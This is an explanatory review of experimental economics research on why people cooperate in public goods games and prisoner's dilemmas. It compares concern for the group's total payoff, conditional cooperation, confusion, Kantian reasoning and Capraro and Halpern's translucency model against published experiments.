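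Much of the decline therefore seems to be a response to others, which neither one-shot model is meant to predict. The lower start suggests that some early giving is meant to encourage others, but one group of 30 isn't enough evidence to establish this. Its members still gave about a third of their money when they couldn't influence anyone, whereas the cooperative equilibrium predicts that they would give nothing in this game.

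Isaac and colleagues found further evidence that people look ahead. In groups of ten with a γ of 0.3, contributions fell more slowly the longer the game was due to last. In a 60-round game, they started at 51 percent and were still at 19 percent at the end. If people were only learning that free riding earns them more, they should have learned it just as quickly in a long game as in a short one.

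The form of the feedback also affects contributions. When Pereda and colleagues told groups of a hundred how many people had given each amount, instead of the average, contributions split into two clusters by the sixth round, with many people giving everything and many giving nothing. The payoffs were identical, so a model based only on payoffs can't explain the change.

These differences help explain why reviews find no simple effect of group size. Nosenzo and colleagues cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Zelmer, which combined 27 public goods experiments and found that larger groups contributed more, though the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. A larger meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades and 229,528 participants, and reports inconsistent support for any effect of group size. It combines public goods games with prisoner's dilemmas, in which a larger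 group does not necessarily make cooperation more valuable. Even among public goods games, averaging over low and high returns would hide the contrast that Nosenzo and colleagues found.

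## Is concern for the group's payoff what makes people cooperate?

The Charness–Rabin threshold matches first-round contributions fairly well in large groups. However, a selfish person who gave only to encourage others would follow the same threshold, so a model can fit average contributions while being wrong about why people contribute. Testing the motive requires experiments in which concern for the group's total payoff leads to different choices than other motives do.

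### Giving more when others give more

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked people how their giving depends on what others give. They put 44 Zurich students, none of them studying economics, into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and the marginal return was 0.4. The students first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens.

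A die throw then picked one student in each group. That student's contribution came from the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost a student real money. The students played only once.

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more on average. Another 13 were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Six students matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Only four matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others.

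Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. The average share of conditional cooperators in their review is 62 percent, according to Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference for Conditional Cooperation*.

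Because the game is linear, a fixed weight on the group's total can't produce this pattern. Each token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, so a student with a group weight of at least 0.5 should enter 20 in every row of the table, and a student with a lower weight should enter zero. The free riders fit this prediction, but none of the 44 students gave everything throughout. Thöni and Volk also found that people who give a steady amount above the minimum are very rare.

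Adding Charness and Rabin's reciprocity term does not make the model fit the conditional cooperators' entries well. The term lowers a player's concern for people who behave badly, so a student's weight might be 0.2 when the others give nothing and 0.6 when they give a lot. But the game is still linear, so the student's entries would jump from 0 to 20 once the weight reached 0.5, and the student would often give far more than the others. Only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average.

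Concern for the lowest payoff explains the pattern better. Suppose the other three all give 8 tokens. A student who has given less than 8 is ahead of them, so another token raises the lowest payoff in the group. A student who has given more than 8 is worst off, so another token reduces the lowest payoff. With δ at 0.5, anyone with a weight between 0.55 and 1 should match the others exactly.

The price estimates from Bruhin and colleagues' Swiss students support the same conclusion. A token in the Zurich game costs 50 cents for each dollar it brings the others. The strong altruists, about 40 percent of the sample, would pay up to 86 cents per dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind, so they should match the others' contributions and then stop. The rest should give nothing. These predictions are reasonably close to what Fischbacher and colleagues found, but they don't explain the students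 who gave less when others gave a lot, and they assume that people care three times as much about three people as about one.

Whether people cooperate conditionally also depends on the payoffs. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022) reports an experiment with eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first. Few second movers cooperated conditionally in all eight games, that is, if and only if the first mover cooperated. Second movers were more likely to cooperate conditionally when they had less to gain from defecting or when defecting would cost the first mover more. People who merely copied the first mover would not have responded to these amounts.

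### Separating the reasons for matching others

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure how much of the pattern comes from each of several motives. They used groups of four with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.75. All participants filled in four contribution tables, and each table removed one more reason for conditioning on the number shown:

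| What the number in the table is | Reasons to give more when it is higher |
|---|---|
| The average the other members chose to give | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality, confusion |
| An average chosen by outsiders, which the other members then have to give | Conformity, inequality, confusion |
| A random average, which the other members have to give | Inequality, confusion |
| A random number unrelated to what the other members give | Confusion |

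Katuščák and Miklánek compared how steeply contributions rose in each table. From this, they attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to confusion, a quarter to dislike of inequality, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity. "Confusion" here includes anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision.

Participants who see four similar tables in a row may not notice how they differ, so in a second experiment one group filled in the first table and another the last. The share due to confusion was 59 percent overall and 45 percent among those who clearly understood the instructions.

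These estimates assume that the motives add up, and they explain only the slope of contributions. Someone with a steady concern for the group's total payoff would give the same extra amount in every row, which would raise the level of giving without changing the slope. The experiment is evidence against the idea that reciprocity is the missing part of the Charness–Rabin model, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to the total.

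In *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games*, Pereda (2024) simulated players who imitate others and ignore payoffs. Each player starts with a guess about how people distribute their contributions, updates it after seeing what the group contributed, and picks an amount at random from the updated distribution. She also included a few players who always gave everything and a few who always gave nothing, in the proportions found in an earlier experiment with groups of a hundred. In 86 percent of simulated groups of that size, most players ended up giving everything or nothing, much as some real groups had.

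With a thousand players, the simulated groups no longer resembled the real ones. The model also leaves out payoffs, so it can't explain why people give more when the marginal return is higher. But it did match the behaviour of groups of a hundred, which shows that a realistic pattern of contributions can arise without any concern for the group.

### Playing with computers

If people give because they care about the group, they should stop when the other members are computers. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, used this idea to estimate that about half of the cooperation in their standard game came from confusion. They noted that an altruist could still contribute to a group of computers to save the experimenter money, since contributing lowers the participant's own earnings.

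Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) applied the test to contribution tables in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. People playing with computers fell into the same types as people playing with humans, including conditional cooperators. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income also cooperated more.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin then had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that gave random amounts. They copied the rules of the Zurich game, paid participants for both tables, and had each of them click a button confirming that they understood they were alone with the computer. The results were:

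| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, the pattern a concern for fairness would produce. Another 65 percent cooperated conditionally with both. The table's layout also mattered. When every entry was preset to 20 tokens, only one of 64 people changed them all to zero for the computers, although changing them was free.

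People gave 34 percent to humans and about 30 percent to computers. If giving to computers measures what people would give without caring about others, concern for others accounts for only about 4 of the 34 percentage points. A Charness–Rabin model fitted to the 34 percent would wrongly attribute all of it to the weight people place on the group's payoff.

That subtraction may remove too much, because people may bring habits of cooperation into a situation where they make no sense. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this but reply that such habits could equally produce cooperation in one-shot games with strangers. Those choices would then come from habit rather than considered concern for the group. Some participants may also have suspected that the computers were really people, though others may have suspected that the people were really computers.

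Burton-Chellew and West also ran a version of the game that hid the public good. As Live Science reported, they told players only that they could put money into a "black box" and would get some amount back. These players gave about as much as people in the standard game, although they had no reason to think that anyone else would benefit. The result shows that people will contribute without any social motive, but it may not hold when they know the payoffs, because someone who doesn't know what a contribution returns has a good reason to experiment.

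### How much does confusion explain?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argue that better training removes most of the confusion. Participants had to answer a quiz about the payoffs correctly before they could start playing. Afterwards, the researchers told them how much the rest of their group had given and asked which contribution would earn them the most. Only 2.5 percent in one experiment and 4 percent in the other got this wrong. Participants gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed.

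In reply, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to a second question, taken from the 2016 study, that Wang and colleagues asked in one of the experiments. Participants had to say whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74 percent got this wrong. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people know they should give nothing once the others' contributions are fixed, yet believe their own choice can influence the others in the same round.

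Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that the extra training reduced confusion. Even after this training, participants gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to social norms, and in *Reply to Strømland et al* they maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

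The difference in giving to human and computer partners is good evidence that some giving is social, even among well-trained participants. It is much weaker evidence that confusion is unimportant, given how many people failed the second question.

In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income. These participants gave about as much as those who had to work it out, which suggests that people don't cooperate only because they lack this information. The result doesn't rule out deeper misunderstandings, because people can read a correct statement and still believe that others will somehow follow their example.

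The debate also bears on why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. Fischbacher and colleagues explain the fall through conditional cooperation. If some people give nothing and most of the others give slightly less than average, each round's average will be lower than the last. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* tested this against the idea that people gradually learn that giving costs them money. The experimenters varied whether players could see their own earnings and what others gave. Contributions fell most when players saw their earnings, whether or not they saw what others gave.

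For Barcelo and Capraro's results, confusion matters in a way that their comprehension questions can't exclude. The 2016 study found that standard control questions don't guarantee understanding. Random mistakes can't explain why people gave more in groups of forty than in groups of four, but a mistaken belief about influence can. Suppose a player thinks that a share r of the others will do whatever the player does. Giving a unit to the public good costs 1 − γ and seems to bring back rγ(N − 1), so the player gives when

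r ≥ (1 − γ) / (γ(N − 1)).

This is the Charness–Rabin threshold again, with the imagined influence r in place of the group weight w. In a group of four with a marginal return of 0.5, a selfish player would have to believe that a third of the others will follow in order to contribute. In a group of forty with the same return, the player would have to believe that only 2.6 percent will. We therefore can't tell from a rise in contributions with group size whether people care about the total or overestimate their influence.

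Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, found that people who made a single decision gave no more when the marginal return was higher. This doesn't fit easily with either explanation, because a higher return lowers the threshold under both. Only 2.8 percent of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task, and leaving them out didn't change the result. The finding contradicts many earlier experiments, and people may respond to the return more reliably when they can compare several games or learn from experience.

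### Doing what is right

People may also cooperate because they think it is the right thing to do. Capraro and Rand tested this in *Do the Right Thing* (2018) with a trade-off game, in which one person divides money among three people by choosing either an equal division or an unequal one with a larger total. The labels on the options presented the equal division as the moral choice to some participants and the larger total as the moral choice to others. The participants also played a prisoner's dilemma or decided how much money to give to a stranger.

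People who chose the option that the labels presented as moral in the trade-off game were more cooperative and generous in the other game, whether that option gave the larger total or the more equal split. A fixed concern for the total can't explain this, because people who chose the larger total would then cooperate more whatever the labels. A fixed concern for equality can't explain it either.

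Payoffs could still matter despite this finding. We can't predict what people will do from a general wish to do right unless we know what they think is right, and they may decide that partly by the benefit to others. This would explain why cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma rises with that benefit. The labels may also have attracted people who wanted to look good to the experimenters, and who might well cooperate in the next game for the same reason.

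Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2020) found a different result in the Stag Hunt. In this game, two players do best if both cooperate, and neither can gain by defecting against a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. They again used the trade-off game with different labels, and found that people who chose the larger total cooperated more in the Stag Hunt, whichever option the labels favoured.

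The difference makes sense if people care about the total but will not pay much to increase it. In a Stag Hunt, someone who expects the other player to cooperate gives up nothing by cooperating too, so even a very small weight on the group's payoff favours cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same person has to give up money to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern cite another experiment, in which people could either give a dollar to an anonymous stranger or burn it. Giving it away raised the total at no cost to the chooser, and over 90 percent did so. Concern for the total may therefore be common but weak, and a sense of duty may explain more of the cooperation when cooperating is expensive.

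### What if everyone did the same?

Someone with a sense of duty might decide whether to contribute by asking what would happen if everyone made the same choice. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull made this idea more precise with a utility function in which a player puts a weight κ, between 0 and 1, on the payoff they would get if everyone did the same as them, and 1 − κ on the payoff they actually expect.

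In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the player's actual payoff by c. If everyone did the same, it would raise the payoff by b − c. The player therefore cooperates when κ(b − c) is at least (1 − κ)c, which simplifies to

κ ≥ c/b.

In the public goods game, contributing a unit lowers the player's actual payoff by 1 − γ, but would raise it by γN − 1 if everyone did the same. The threshold for the weight on this imagined payoff is (1 − γ)/(γ(N − 1)). Both thresholds are the same as for a player who gives weight to the group's payoff, although this player cares only about his or her own payoff, real or imagined. An experiment that varies only the payoffs or the group size in these games therefore could not distinguish the two motives.

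The two motives lead to different choices in Capraro and Barcelo's game, where contributions after the tenth add nothing. Someone who cares about the total should defect if ten others cooperate. But in a group of a hundred, each player would get 50 cents if everyone cooperated and 10 cents if nobody did. A player who asks what would happen if everyone did the same will therefore cooperate with a κ of only 0.2.

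This model fits behaviour in large groups better than concern for the group's total payoff does, since about 40 percent of people cooperated in groups of a hundred. The threshold falls from 0.5 with three players to 0.11 with ten, then rises to 0.2, so the model also predicts that cooperation rises steeply and then falls by a smaller amount. It does so without assuming that people are unsure how many others will cooperate. But like the Charness–Rabin model, it can't explain why groups of three cooperated about as much as groups of a hundred.

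The prediction also depends on what "the same" means. A more sophisticated player might ask what would happen if everyone cooperated with the same probability. In a group of a hundred, the best common probability is 17 percent, the same as for people who care only about the group's total payoff.

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Boris van Leeuwen and Alger tried to separate concern for the other player's payoff from the Kantian motive of asking "what if everyone did this?" They used games in which one player moves after the other, where the two motives can lead to different choices. They also asked participants what they expected others to do. Their estimates suggest that both motives influence choices, with large differences between people. A weight on the group's payoff estimated only from cooperation in social dilemmas would combine the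 two motives.

### Players who think others will notice

Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate because they fear that others will notice if they don't. Game theory normally assumes that a player can change plans without anyone else reacting, but Capraro and Halpern's "translucent" players think their intentions may show. A player who planned to cooperate but is tempted to defect worries that the other player will sense the temptation and defect too.

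Players in an anonymous online game can't see each other's faces, but Capraro and Halpern argue that they bring beliefs from everyday life, where others often do find out what people are planning. They cite research showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people give more and litter less. This evidence makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that people playing anonymous games expect others to detect their plans.

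In the model, each player who intends to cooperate has two beliefs. The first, α, is the chance that any other player will notice a switch to defection and respond by defecting. The second, β, is the chance that another player will cooperate if they notice nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player expects βb − c from cooperating. Defecting saves the cost, but lowers the chance that the other player cooperates from β to (1 − α)β, so the expected payoff is (1 − α)βb. Comparing the two, the player cooperates when

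αβb > c.

In the public goods game, defecting saves 1 − γ for each unit withheld. Of the N − 1 others, the player expects a share αβ to stop contributing as a result, and each of them would have added γ to the player's payoff. The player cooperates when

αβγ(N − 1) > 1 − γ.

If α is zero, neither condition can hold and the player defects, as in standard game theory. Otherwise, both conditions are the Charness–Rabin thresholds with αβ in place of w. Four quite different motives therefore make the same prediction. With c and b as the cost of cooperating and the total benefit to the others, a player cooperates when the quantity in the last column is at least c/b:

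| Why the player cooperates | What has to be at least c/b |
|---|---|
| Cares about the group's total | Group weight, w |
| Asks what would happen if everyone did the same | Weight on that question, κ |
| Wrongly thinks others will follow | Share who would follow, r |
| Fears that others will notice a defection | Chance of notice times chance of cooperation, αβ |

This is why translucent players respond to payoffs as Charness–Rabin players do. If the population contains people with every combination of α and β, more will cooperate when the benefit rises, the cost falls or the group in a public goods game grows. The model shares a weakness with the one-parameter Charness–Rabin function. It predicts no change in cooperation as the group grows in the N-person prisoner's dilemma, because its condition stays at αβb > c.

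Capraro and Halpern report that, of the approaches they know of, only their model and the full Charness–Rabin function predict all six of their regularities, with the possible exception of Bolton and Ockenfels's model. This claim needs a qualification for price competition. Cooperation eventually collapses as the number of sellers grows, but whether it falls between two and four sellers depends on how beliefs vary in the population. Suppose prices can range from 2 to 100, and a seller has an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.5. With two sellers, charging 100 brings an expected 25 and undercutting by one brings 29.7, so the seller undercuts. With four sellers, the figures are 3.1 and 2.7, so the seller charges 100, because with more rivals it is more likely that one of them will notice the undercutting.

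### How plausible are the beliefs?

The Traveler's Dilemma is where the model does best. Capraro and Halpern assume that each traveller expects the other to claim either the highest amount or the lowest. Their printed condition contains a mistake, since it would let a traveller with an α of zero claim 300 even though claiming 299 pays more. Reworking the step gives a condition for not undercutting by one, when α is below one half:

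penalty ≤ [1 + α(H − L − 1)] / (1 − 2α),

where H and L are the highest and lowest claims. With claims from 180 to 300 and a penalty of 5, a traveller needs to see only a 3 percent chance that the other will notice, and a 4 percent chance that the other would otherwise claim 300. With a penalty of 180, the chance of notice has to be at least 37 percent. Even a traveller who is certain that the other will notice has to expect at least a 60 percent chance of a claim of 300.

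These figures fit Goeree and Holt's results. A slight fear of detection is also more plausible than the group weight of 0.67 that the Charness–Rabin model would require for most of their students.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the required beliefs are much less plausible. When the benefit was twice the cost, people in Capraro, Jordan and Rand's experiment gave 58 percent of their money on average. If they expected others to cooperate at that rate, they would also have had to believe there was an 86 percent chance that an anonymous partner would notice a defection. When the benefit was ten times the cost, a 13 percent chance would have been enough. Like the cooperative equilibrium, the model is worst at explaining cooperation when the benefit is small.

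Contribution tables are an even harder test. In the Zurich experiment, the student whose table counted was responding to contributions the others had already made. The others couldn't react, so a translucent player should have entered zero in every row, but only 13 of 44 students did. The cooperative equilibrium also fails here, because it assumes players care only about their own earnings, and such players gain nothing by giving once the others have chosen.

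Some evidence suggests that concern for the group's payoff isn't what makes people cooperate. Capraro and Halpern cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 63 percent of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice, but about 90 percent did when they knew it. Fear of detection and the belief that others will follow one's example both predict this increase, since a player can't influence a choice that the other has already made, while a fixed concern for the total payoff predicts no change.

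### What could separate translucency from concern for the total

Capraro and Halpern think it is hard to distinguish their translucency model from Charness and Rabin's using social dilemmas alone. But it could help to test their prediction that people make higher claims in the Traveler's Dilemma when the range of possible claims is wider. With a penalty of 5, a traveller needs a 3 percent chance of being noticed to make a high claim worthwhile when the range is 120, and a 14 percent chance when it is 20, because being caught loses the traveller less in the narrow range. The weight on the group's payoff needed to match a claim of 300 is 0.67 in both cases. If claims near the maximum were rarer in the narrow range, that would favour translucency over the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model.

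Capraro and Halpern instead propose a choice in which nobody can retaliate. One person decides whether to gain a sum of money while a stranger loses the same amount, or to lose it while the stranger gains. The total is the same either way, so a Charness–Rabin player will keep the money, or at most be indifferent. According to the published version of their paper, about one person in six strictly preferred to give it away. (An earlier draft reports that 25 percent chose to do so.)

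To explain this, Capraro and Halpern extend their model so that players also worry about what their wider social group will think. A player who believes that friends might hear about the sacrifice and would admire it could prefer to give the money away. This version can also explain the Zurich students, who might have felt uncomfortable about exploiting generous partners even if those partners couldn't respond. However, it no longer relies on money payoffs alone, because it needs assumptions about what a player's friends approve of and how much the player values their approval. It also becomes hard to distinguish from a simple wish to do what is right.

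Measuring α would be a more direct test. Experimenters could ask participants how likely they think others are to detect a defection, or vary how well they protect anonymity, and see whether cooperation changes. Capraro and Halpern call for such measurements, and they don't claim that translucency is the only reason people cooperate.
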